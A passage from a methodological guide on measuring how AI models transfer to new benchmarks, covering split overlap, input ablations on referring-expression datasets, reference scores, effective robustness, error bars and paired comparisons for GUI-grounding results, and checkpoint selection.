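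Its validation and test portions also overlap. They contain 7,231 and 9,467 photographs, but the benchmark has only 9,735 in total, so 6,963 must be in both. The same calculation for objects gives 8,900 in both portions. A developer who tunes a model on the validation portion has therefore used many of the test objects. Chen and colleagues encourage testers to combine the two portions, which is reasonable if the developers have tuned on neither.

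### Telling a format failure from a failure to locate

When a capable model scores close to zero, the tester should look at its raw answers before concluding anything. Some may contain no coordinates, or coordinates outside the screen. Plotting 50 of the remaining misses on their screenshots will often reveal a pattern, such as every click landing too far to the left.

The next check tests little besides the answer format. The tester places one large red square on a blank 1920 by 1080 image, asks the model to click it, and repeats the test with the square in ten different places. If the model's horizontal positions are always about 0.52 times the true ones and its vertical positions about 0.93 times, the model is answering in thousandths of the image's width and height, because these ratios are 1,000 ÷ 1,920 and 1,000 ÷ 1,080. If the answers are scattered at random, no conversion will help.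 The squares should be well away from the diagonal, because otherwise swapped horizontal and vertical coordinates are hard to notice.

The tester can then convert the saved answers and score them again without rerunning the model. The tester should work out the conversion from the red squares or the developers' instructions. Trying several conversions on the benchmark and keeping the one with the highest score would fit the scoring rule to the test answers.

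For the misses that remain, the tester can put a numbered mark on every visible element and ask for a number instead of a position. A model that picks the right number but clicks in the wrong place has identified the target but failed to locate it accurately. The marks can cover small icons or confuse the model, so the tester should first check that the model can use them on easy items. The tester can also crop the image around the target and enlarge it. If the model succeeds only on the enlarged version, the target was probably too small in the original image, although cropping also removes competing elements.

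Suppose a model hits 10 of 1,000 targets at first and 310 after conversion. The tester then gives the model numbered marks for the 690 remaining misses, and it picks the right element in 200 of them. The score to report is 31%, with a note about the conversion, because the 200 items still count as misses.

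## Choosing baselines and reference scores

A score of 60% on a new benchmark can be good or bad, depending on the reference scores. If a system that never reads the instructions scores 50%, the model has shown little ability to follow them. If people who are new to the benchmark score 65%, the model does nearly as well as they do.

The transfer gap is the difference between a system's score on the target benchmark and a stated reference score. Testers can choose among several references, and the gap means something different for each. The work required ranges from a few extra runs to getting results from dozens of models.

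### Removing part of the input

A tester can run the same system with some of the information withheld. If the score hardly falls, the benchmark can't show that the system uses that information.

In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) did this on RefCOCOg with systems that pick the described object from a set of boxes. One of them, CMN, splits a phrase into a subject, an object and the relationship between them.

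| Input to CMN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full phrase | 70.5% |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7% |
| All words, in random order | 67.5% |
| Nouns only | 64.2% |
| No phrase, only the photograph and boxes | 41.1% |
| Random choice of box | 20.4% |

CMN's score fell only 1.8 points without the verbs and prepositions that express relationships. With no phrase at all, it still found the right object twice as often as guessing would. Cirik and colleagues trace this to the dataset's makers, who chose an object to describe only if the photograph contained others of the same type. A system can therefore learn to ignore a lone backpack.

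These figures come from separate copies of CMN, each trained from scratch on the altered input. The 41.1% therefore shows how well a system can score on that input after training on the dataset, but it doesn't show that the ordinary CMN ignores phrases. A zero-shot system hasn't been trained on the dataset, so the more relevant test is to alter its input without retraining it. However, shuffled words are also unlike the text the system was trained on, so some of the drop may come from this mismatch rather than the lost information.

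In *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) showed five online workers each RefCOCOg test item with its words shuffled and asked them to choose the right object from the marked boxes. For 83.7% of the items, at least three of the five chose correctly, so Akula and colleagues conclude that these items don't require sentence structure.

The true share of items that don't need word order may be lower. If shuffling left the workers guessing at random between two objects, a majority of the five would still choose the right one half the time. The 16.3% of items they got wrong would then be only half of those that need word order, leaving about 67% that don't.

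Akula and colleagues put the items that people solved in Ref-Easy and the rest in Ref-Hard. For a third set, Ref-Adv, they had workers write new phrases for the Ref-Hard photographs, using mostly the same words to describe a different object. For example, "the blue bike behind the red car" became "the red car behind the blue bike".

| | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
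| MattNet | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| ViLBERT | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| People, with the words in order | 98% | 95% | 96% |

CMN's 19-point drop on Ref-Adv suggests that it doesn't handle sentence structure, although its nearly equal scores on Ref-Easy and Ref-Hard could be read as evidence that it does. Akula and colleagues point out that a model can do well on Ref-Hard through biases learned in training, such as picking objects that were often the target. Ref-Adv changes the target while keeping the words, which makes such biases much less useful.

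These models are old. In *Ref-Adv*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on newer ones and built a different dataset with the same name. Each of its 5,000 targets appears in a photograph with at least two other objects of the same kind, including one that nearly fits the description. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model from 2025, without retraining.

| Input | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
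|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original phrase | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| One descriptor removed | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| Words in random order | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| "the one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |

The model lost 16% of its score on RefCOCOg and 29% on the new dataset when the words were shuffled, so the new dataset is a better test of whether a model understands sentences. It is also still difficult, as the best model that Dong and colleagues list, the largest Qwen3.5, scored 68.0% on a public subset of 1,142 items.

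The result for removing a descriptor is harder to interpret. The phrases are meant to contain only necessary information, so a phrase with one descriptor missing should fit at least two objects. Yet accuracy fell by only 6.4 points. Some descriptors may have been unnecessary, or the model may not have been using them. A model that had wrongly chosen the near match could also switch to the target by luck, which would offset part of the loss in accuracy. Counting both the answers that changed from right to wrong and those that changed from wrong to right would show how often this happened.

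Dong and colleagues interpret the scores for "the one" as a sign of bias from training on data from the same source as the benchmark. Target size could also explain the scores. The smallest targets are about 105 pixels wide in RefCOCO and 30 in the new dataset, so a model that always picks a prominent object would do better on RefCOCO even without training on similar data. Scoring a simple rule, such as "choose the largest object", would show how much of the 35.1% can be achieved without such training.

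Removing the instruction is more useful for detecting exposure in screen-based benchmarks, because a screen has too many elements for guessing to work. A model that receives only a ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot and the words "click the target" can't know which element the annotator chose. If it hit 30% of the targets anyway, it had probably seen the items before. A score of a few per cent could occur without exposure, since some screenshots may show a dialogue box with one obvious button.

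### Trained systems and people

The usual upper reference is a system fine-tuned on the benchmark's own training split. Kosmos-2, for example, trailed the fine-tuned FIBER by 27 to 40 points on the RefCOCO datasets. Such a gap does not reflect only missing ability, because fine-tuning also teaches a system the annotators' conventions, such as whether the box around a cup includes the saucer, and patterns specific to the dataset, such as that a backpack is never the target when it is the only one in the image. A zero-shot system has had no chance to learn either.

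To estimate how much of the gap comes from the benchmark's conventions, a tester can have people judge the zero-shot system's misses. Each judge should see the picture and the phrase with either the system's answer or the benchmark's, without being told which. Suppose the zero-shot system scores 60% and the fine-tuned one 90%, and people accept the zero-shot system's answer on 12 of its 40 misses per 100 items. Convention then explains at most 12 points of the 30-point gap, and possibly fewer, because the fine-tuned system could have missed some of the same items.

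If a benchmark has no training split, testers can't get a reference score from a model trained on it. The nearest substitute is a system trained on closely related data, such as the Objects365 detector that Li and colleagues ran on COCO or, for UI-Vision, a model trained on GroundCUA. Testers should describe such a system as a substitute, because it hasn't learned all of the benchmark's conventions.

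A human score is often a fairer reference, because people who are new to a benchmark don't know its conventions either. If they reach 96%, unfamiliar conventions can't be a large obstacle for anyone who understands the task as people do. But the fairness of the comparison also depends on how researchers collected the score. Akula and colleagues' workers chose among marked boxes, so their task was easier than that of a model that draws its own boxes and has to guess how tight to make them.

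Their human scores also come from a vote among three people. If each person is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

A majority vote can reach 96% even if each person is right only about 88% of the time. A model that scored 90% would then do worse than the vote but better than a typical person. The scores are also based on 100 items per set, so the difference between 95% and 98% could easily be chance.

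Dong and colleagues kept an item only if all three annotators judged the phrase correct and unambiguous, and 18.7% of the phrases written by language models passed. People should therefore do very well on the remaining items. This supports the quality of the labels, but it isn't an independent measure of how well people do the task.

Human scores can also show whether a new test set is simply harder. ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, built by closely following the original procedure. Most ImageNet models score about 12 points lower on it, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. People classify both sets about equally well, according to research cited by Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Bad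 labels or unrecognisable pictures are therefore unlikely to explain the models' lower scores.

### Adapting on a few examples

A few labelled examples can help separate convention from ability. Ten examples may be enough to show a system that the annotators leave out the saucer, but they probably won't teach it to see small objects. Suppose a system scores 60% zero-shot, 82% after ten examples and 90% after full fine-tuning. Ten examples closed 22 points of the 30-point gap, so those 22 points were probably due to conventions or the answer format.

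*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applies a related method to language models. It compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher.

Wang and Heckel adapted every model in two stages. They first used reinforcement learning on a single labelled example to teach the form of the task. They then trained on the unlabelled test questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority of the model's attempts, as Du and colleagues did with screenshots. After this, the average gap almost disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead.

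Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task. Their results show that the base model could catch up with only one new labelled example. But the second stage includes a good deal of practice at mathematics, so the results don't show that the base model lacked only familiarity. The practice may have made its reasoning more reliable, while the fine-tuned versions gained less because they had already received similar training. Scores after the first stage alone would be better evidence about the effect of format and convention.

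Models adapted on half of the MATH500 benchmark scored nearly the same on both halves, which rules out memorised answers as the main cause of their improvement. But the two halves contain the same kinds of problem, so the result doesn't show whether the models got better at mathematics or only became more familiar with them.

A gap that closes quickly can still reflect missing ability if the examples contain the missing knowledge. One labelled screenshot can teach a model what Photoshop's dodge tool looks like, which is knowledge of the software rather than of how annotators draw boxes. Testers can limit this by taking the examples from programs that aren't in the scored items.

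The gain may also have little to do with this benchmark, since any ten screen examples might lead a model to answer with coordinates. As a control, the tester can use ten examples from another benchmark with the same answer format. If these raise the score from 60% to 75%, and ten examples from the target benchmark raise it from 60% to 82%, only about 7 of the 22 points gained are specific to the target benchmark.

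A gap that closes slowly is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because the annotators may follow conventions too complicated or inconsistent to learn from ten examples, or the adaptation method may be poor. The choice of examples also affects the result, so the tester should repeat the experiment with several random sets.

### Comparing models with different training data

Psychologists who test how well rats navigate mazes treat earlier practice on similar mazes as a confound. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) adapts such tests for software agents in a simulated arena. In the accompanying competition, the tests were secret, but entrants could train their agents on any arrangement of the arena. A win therefore reflects the combined merit of an entry's learning method and training programme.

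If a language model scores 10 points higher than one from another company, it may have a better architecture or more relevant training data. A buyer may not care which, but anyone claiming that a method generalises better has to separate the two. Outsiders seldom can, because most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) document in *Position*.

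Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, such as adding multiple-choice questions to the training data. They don't regard it as cheating, but it makes models hard to compare. Even a complete search for copied test items would miss much of it.

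Developers can also match training data to a benchmark by selecting ordinary text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and uses the scores to choose training data. Even top-ranked documents had a similarity of only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the closest match, so a search for duplicates would not flag most of them.

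Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and compared models trained before and after November 2023. Newer models often use more computing power, so they controlled for it with this equation:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

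Here r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computation used in training, and c is the logarithm of the computation at which models begin to beat guessing. α is the gain in accuracy for each unit increase in log C beyond c. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. Suppose guessing gives 25%, models begin to improve at 10²² operations, and each tenfold increase adds 10 points. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should score 35%. If θ is 7 points, a newer model trained with the same computation should score 42%.

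Newer models had an estimated advantage over older ones of about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K, improved older models much more than newer ones. The remaining difference was small and not statistically significant. Fine-tuning moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

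Two further experiments support their explanation. In one, they fine-tuned copies of the older models on the task data. The copies gained a lead over the originals similar to that of the newer models, and, as before, fine-tuning both groups removed it. In the other, they changed only the format of the questions. On two more benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the test compared the probabilities of the full answers, but they had a large lead when the same questions became lettered choices. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the letters were removed. Memorised questions can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats.

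The results are more convincing for MMLU than for GSM8K. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, not skill at answering multiple-choice questions. But 600,000 worked mathematics examples can teach a model both mathematics and the test format. If newer models learned more mathematics in pre-training, that is a real advantage for anyone who uses them as they are. Training the older models on those examples removes the advantage but doesn't show that it was false.

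The adjusted scores also depend on the fine-tuning data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500 varied by over 16 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues themselves note that the method takes extra computation and that suitable data may not exist. Outsiders also can't fine-tune many commercial models.

For open models that click on screens, a tester could fine-tune each one on the same few thousand examples from a dataset unrelated to the benchmark, then report its scores before and after. The score before fine-tuning is more useful to someone who plans to use the model unchanged, and the score after is more useful to someone who plans to train it further.

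### Effective robustness

A high score under distribution shift may show only that a model is strong on every test. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure that removes this effect:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the reference test

The prediction comes from a trend line fitted to many ordinary models. The line is usually straight if each accuracy p is first converted to log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

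log-odds of predicted accuracy = w × log-odds of reference accuracy + b

The fit determines w and b. If w is 1 and b is −ln 2, the line halves the odds of a correct answer. The table applies this line to two models that Taori and colleagues invented as an illustration.

| Model | Reference accuracy | Odds | Halved odds | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
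| A | 80% | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | 75% | +8.3 |
| B | 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 81.8% | 76% | −5.8 |

Model A is more robust in this sense, but B still scores one point higher on the shifted test, so B is the better choice for someone who only needs accuracy on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when developers add a technique to an existing model. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. On one test with neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist deliberately misleading pixel changes had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5. Their accuracy fell less than expected between the two tests, but it started lower.

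Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most techniques meant to improve robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Larger and more varied training data helped most consistently, but only slightly. On newly collected datasets, the best of the accurate models had effective robustness of 1 to 2 points, and one model trained on 300 million images had −0.23.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the trend on over 3,000 models. The line explained 99.6% of the variation between models from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 (R² = 0.996) and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it.

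However, the trend doesn't hold for every shift. On slides of breast tissue, models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one, where guessing gives 50%. On small images with random noise added, R² was only 0.44. Testers therefore need to plot the models before calculating effective robustness, because a model's distance from the line means little if the other models don't follow it.

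CLIP was the clearest exception to the ImageNet trend, losing only about 6 points on ImageNetV2, half the usual drop. It differed from earlier models in several ways, including its 400 million training images and its use of captions, and Fang and colleagues tried to find which difference explained the smaller drop.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" compares two models trained on the same 463,622 ImageNet images, one with the original captions recovered from Flickr and the other with class labels. Both followed the same trend, and neither was as robust as CLIP. Another model was trained without a language model on images from YFCC, a more varied Flickr collection. It learned first from the images alone, then from class names found in the captions by simple word matching. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, close to the 37.9% of a CLIP model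 trained on the same collection, and had similar effective robustness. The paper concludes that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied training images, and that captions help mainly by making such images easy to collect.

Effective robustness also depends on the choice of reference test. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the reference, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when the reference was a test set drawn from YFCC.

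A model scores lower on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. The trend line therefore predicts a lower score under shift, and the model beats that prediction. Miller and colleagues saw a related effect when they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. The models' scores dropped less on a newer version of CIFAR-10 than the trend predicted, probably because they hadn't had the advantage of training on the original.

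Shi and colleagues suggest predicting the shifted score from two reference tests, one for each source of training data. In one comparison, adding a second reference to CIFAR-10 reduced the ImageNet models' average effective robustness from 3.9 points to 0.6 and the average prediction error from 2.2 points to 0.95. A second reference can only improve the fit to the models used, so part of the drop in error is automatic. Shi and colleagues also report that CLIP's advantage shrinks. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the training data matter most, but it suggests that some of CLIP's apparent robustness came from a reference test that favoured the other models.

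Boglioni and colleagues' results on language models suggest that effective robustness may not be a general quality of a model. A model may do better than the trend predicts on sketches and worse on unusual viewpoints, so testers should report effective robustness separately for each shift.

For GUI grounding, it is hard to find a reference that matches the models' training data, which many developers don't disclose. Nearly saturated benchmarks also give imprecise predictions. A score of 95.6% on ScreenSpot-v2's 1,272 items has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. If the trend line for a harder benchmark divided the odds by 20, the predicted score could be from 46% to 60%. A model that scored 55% might then be 9 points above the trend or 5 below it.

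## Combining benchmarks and checking the result against use

If a benchmark's designers collected a second set of items in the same way, a model would score slightly differently on it. A tester should therefore estimate how large a score difference chance could produce before explaining why one model beat another.

### How precise one score is

If a model scores p on n items that each count as a hit or a miss, the usual 95% interval is

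p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The part after 1.96 is the standard error, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing beside every score. BiGrounder's 4-billion-parameter model scored 66.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro's 1,581 items and 69.5% on OSWorld-G's 564 items with the refined instructions. The margins are

ScreenSpot-Pro: 1.96 × √(0.666 × 0.334 ÷ 1,581) ≈ 2.3 points

OSWorld-G: 1.96 × √(0.695 × 0.305 ÷ 564) ≈ 3.8 points

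Shi and colleagues list GUI-Owl-1.5-4B, a model the same size as BiGrounder, at 66.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro. It got about three more items right than BiGrounder, a difference too small to be evidence that it is better.

### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. An item that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. Like McNemar's test, a paired comparison uses only the items on which the models disagree. If A is the number that only the first model got right and B the number that only the second got right, then

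difference = (A − B) ÷ n

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(A + B) ÷ n

Suppose two models score 66.6% and 64.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difference of 32 items. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of items gives a margin of error of 3.3 points, so the 2-point difference could be chance. If the models disagree on only 158 items, split 95 to 63, the paired margin is 1.6 points and the difference is statistically significant. If they disagree on 396 items, split 214 to 182, the paired margin is 2.5 points and the difference isn't significant.

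Readers of published tables seldom have the item-level results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of language models, that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's own score. On ScreenSpot-Pro, that would make the margin for a difference about 2.3 points. This figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has established the rule for clicking on screens.

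The number of items needed follows from the same reasoning. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ when the models disagree on a share d of the items, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × d ÷ δ²

Miller's example, which assumes a variance equivalent to 11% disagreement, requires 969 items to detect a 3-point difference. Wang's rule implies 22% disagreement for a score of 66.6%, which raises the requirement to about 1,900 items. Of the five screen benchmarks described at the start, only UI-Vision has that many items.

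Comparing many models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 54% of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 shared questions and recommends pairing the results and correcting for the number of comparisons before ranking models.

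### Items that are not independent

ScreenSpot has about two instructions per screenshot. An unusual layout may cause a model to fail both, so two instructions from one screenshot provide less information than two from different screenshots. The same applies to Shi and colleagues' paraphrase test, which has four instructions per target.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions. To do this for screenshots, a computer draws them at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the score from all the items on each one drawn. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores gives the interval.

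Each ScreenSpot-Pro item has its own screenshot, but screenshots of one program share menus and icons. Li and colleagues, who built the benchmark, published separate scores for 23 applications and three operating systems. OS-Atlas-7B, the best model at launch with 18.9% overall, scored 2.9% on AutoCAD and 54.0% on the statistics program EViews. Miller's formula for grouped items takes such differences into account:

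standard error = √(sum over groups of (hits − expected hits)²) ÷ n

The expected hits are the group's number of items multiplied by the overall accuracy. Microsoft Word has 84 items, so OS-Atlas-7B should have hit about 15.9 of them, but it hit 37. Word therefore contributes 21.1², or about 446, to the sum. The total over all 26 groups is about 1,384, which gives

1.96 × √1,384 ÷ 1,581 ≈ 4.6 points

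The ordinary formula gives 1.9 points. The smaller margin is appropriate for estimating how OS-Atlas-7B would do on more items from the same programs, and the larger one for estimating how it would do with other professional software. Miller found ratios from 1.1 to 3.05 between the two kinds of standard error on three language benchmarks, so the ratio of 2.4 here isn't unusual.

### Five items in Photoshop

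Intervals matter most for small subsets, where the usual formula also works worst. OS-Atlas-7B hit one of the 34 AutoCAD targets, and the formula gives an interval from −2.7% to 8.6%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show in simulations that such intervals are usually too narrow on small test sets. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which common statistical software can calculate. For AutoCAD, the Wilson interval runs from 0.5% to 14.9%.

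Zhang and colleagues used Photoshop to study how to specialise Phi-Ground for one program. They tested it on the 51 Photoshop items in ScreenSpot-Pro and on their own set of 213 Photoshop items, labelled by another team. The scores on the ScreenSpot-Pro items match whole numbers of hits out of 51.

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro, Photoshop | Hits out of 51 | Own Photoshop set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special Photoshop data | 39.2% | 20 | 68.1% |
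| Photoshop data in the main training | 41.2% | 21 | 71.8% |
| The same, then fine-tuning with more Photoshop data | 43.1% | 22 | 74.8% |
| The same main training, then learning from its own right and wrong attempts | 49.0% | 25 | 76.8% |

The rise from 39.2% to 49.0% is only five items, and the Wilson intervals for the two scores overlap (27% to 53% and 36% to 62%). A paired comparison couldn't make the difference significant either. Even if the model gained five items and lost none, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 6% of the time. If it gained eight and lost three, the figure would be 23%.

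The developers' own set is more informative than the 51 public items, which add little evidence. The 8.7-point gain on that set slightly exceeds the 8.4-point margin of error for two separate samples, and the paired margin is probably smaller. Training on Photoshop therefore probably helped with Photoshop.

### Why more items do not replace more datasets

Adding items reduces the error in a model's score on one dataset. It doesn't reduce the error from having chosen that dataset instead of another. If testers want to estimate average accuracy over many possible datasets, and they weight each dataset equally, then

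variance of the estimate = (variance between datasets + sampling variance within one) ÷ number of datasets

Suppose a model's true accuracy averages 65% but varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Test | Total items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset of 1,000 items | 1,000 | 10.1 points |
| One dataset of 10,000 items | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| Five datasets of 200 items | 1,000 | 4.7 points |

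Adding nine thousand items from the same source barely reduces the error, while dividing the original thousand among five sources halves it. This assumes that the five datasets are independent draws from the range of uses the tester cares about. ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-v2 aren't independent, because they share most of their items, and treating them as two datasets would count most of those items twice.

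### What an average over five benchmarks hides

Shi and colleagues summarise BiGrounder's results with an average over five benchmarks, which rose from 65.2% for the starting model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to 72.8%.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B | BiGrounder-4B | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Vision | 26.9% | 46.6% | 19.7 | 27% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 59.3% | 66.6% | 7.3 | 18% |
| MMBench-GUI L2 | 81.2% | 87.5% | 6.3 | 34% |
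| OSWorld-G, refined wording | 65.3% | 69.5% | 4.2 | 12% |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 93.5% | 93.9% | 0.4 | 6% |
| Average | 65.2% | 72.8% | 7.6 | |

ScreenSpot-Pro is the only benchmark whose gain was close to the 7.6-point average. UI-Vision supplies 52% of the average gain, and without it the average falls to about 4.6 points. BiGrounder was trained partly on GroundCUA, which has the same origin as UI-Vision, so the smaller figure deserves more weight for readers interested in unfamiliar software.

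The choice matters even more in comparisons with other models. BiGrounder's average is 5.0 points higher than GUI-Owl-1.5-4B's, but the lead shrinks to 1.5 points without UI-Vision. Shi and colleagues tested GUI-Owl on UI-Vision themselves, and scores on that benchmark can depend heavily on the prompt, which is another reason to report the lead both with and without it.

An average also depends on how it weights its parts. The equal weights in the table make one OSWorld-G item count almost ten times as much as one UI-Vision item. Pooling all the items from ScreenSpot-Pro, ScreenSpot-v2, UI-Vision and OSWorld-G would give UI-Vision 62% of the weight and raise the average gain over those four benchmarks from 7.9 points to 13.8. Neither weighting is correct in general, and someone who mainly wants an agent for phones would learn more from the phone items than from either average.

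The small gain on ScreenSpot-v2 has a margin of about 1.3 points by Wang's rule, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.7. This is reasonable evidence that the training did no serious harm on everyday screens, but not that it helped there. A developer who wants to claim that a change did no harm should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, and check that the interval excludes a loss that large.

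### Choosing a model by its test scores

If a benchmark has no validation split, its test items are the most convenient guide for deciding when to stop training, which data to include and which version to release.

Zhang and colleagues report that Phi-Ground's scores on different benchmarks fluctuated during training, so they tested it at regular intervals and kept the checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, that performed best across all of them. They used several benchmarks, including their own, to avoid fitting the model to any one. They also suspect that some other developers had been optimising for ScreenSpot-v2, since certain models did well there without a similar advantage on newer benchmarks.

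Choosing the best of several checkpoints selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, but chance makes their scores on one benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points above the true value. If the developers instead choose by the average of five benchmarks with independent errors of that size, the highest average will be only 0.7 points too high on average. Zhang and colleagues' use of several benchmarks therefore reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

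The effect is much larger on small subsets. Phi-Ground's 49.0% on the Photoshop items came from one of at least ten variants of the final training method. The developers published the four that performed best, which scored between 43.1% and 49.0%. If ten variants were equally good and their results varied by chance with a standard deviation of two items, the highest would typically score about three items, or 6 points, above the average.

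Developers can avoid this by choosing settings on data that they won't report. Shi and colleagues chose two settings of BiGrounder's reward on a subset of ScaleCUA, part of their training data, so that choice didn't depend on test scores. Phi-Ground's developers could have chosen the checkpoint on their private Windows set and used the public benchmarks only for the final scores. A developer with only public data can split ScreenSpot-Pro by program, choose settings on one half and report scores on the other. The margin of error for a score of 66.6% would grow from 2.3 to about 3.3 points, but the choice wouldn't depend on the reported half.

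### How much repeated use inflates scores

Despite these risks, the best-known studies of repeated test use found that it inflated scores only a little. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2 partly to find out whether years of competition had fitted image classifiers to ImageNet's test images. If so, newer models would have improved more on the old images than on the new ones. Accuracy was lower on the new set, but gains on the old images came with slightly larger gains on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to new images that were slightly harder for the models, rather than to adaptation to the old test set.

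Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, provides another natural experiment. Entrants can repeatedly check their scores on a public portion of the test data, while a hidden portion decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared scores on the two portions in over 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

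These results are reassuring about large test sets, but they may not apply to small ones. Researchers usually report ImageNet scores on 50,000 images, where the standard error at 76% accuracy is about 0.2 points. On 51 Photoshop items, it is about 7 points, so chance has far more effect when developers select the model that scores best. Both studies also concern choices made by looking at scores. Training on material related to the benchmark is a separate problem and can raise scores by much more, as it did for the models trained on GroundCUA.

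### How text retrieval handles the problem

Researchers in text retrieval, the task of finding documents that answer a query, have run zero-shot tests on large collections of datasets for years. *BEIR* (2021) assembled 18 public datasets from different tasks and subject areas and tested ten retrieval systems on them. BM25, a simple baseline that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, was hard to beat, and several computationally efficient neural systems often did worse. This is a good reason to include a method that needs little computation and no training in every transfer test.

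The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, or MTEB, covers retrieval and other uses of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Many models on its public leaderboard had trained on the training splits of its datasets. To make this visible, the leaderboard shows a zero-shot score, which Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, define as

zero-shot score = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on ÷ all datasets in the benchmark)

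A model trained on 2 of 40 datasets would score 95%. The leaderboard at first hid every model scoring below 100% but showed models whose training data were unknown. This penalised developers for being honest, because disclosing a single dataset could hide a strong model. After complaints, the maintainers replaced the filter with more detailed information.

The score is easy to calculate and makes disclosure routine, but it treats every use of a dataset as equally serious and ignores related data. On the five benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' table, GTA1 would score 80% because its training data include UI-Vision, while BiGrounder would score 100% because GroundCUA has a different name from UI-Vision. Yet GTA1 gained little on UI-Vision over its base model, while BiGrounder-4B gained 19.7 points. A label for screen benchmarks would also need to record whether the training and test datasets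 share an origin.

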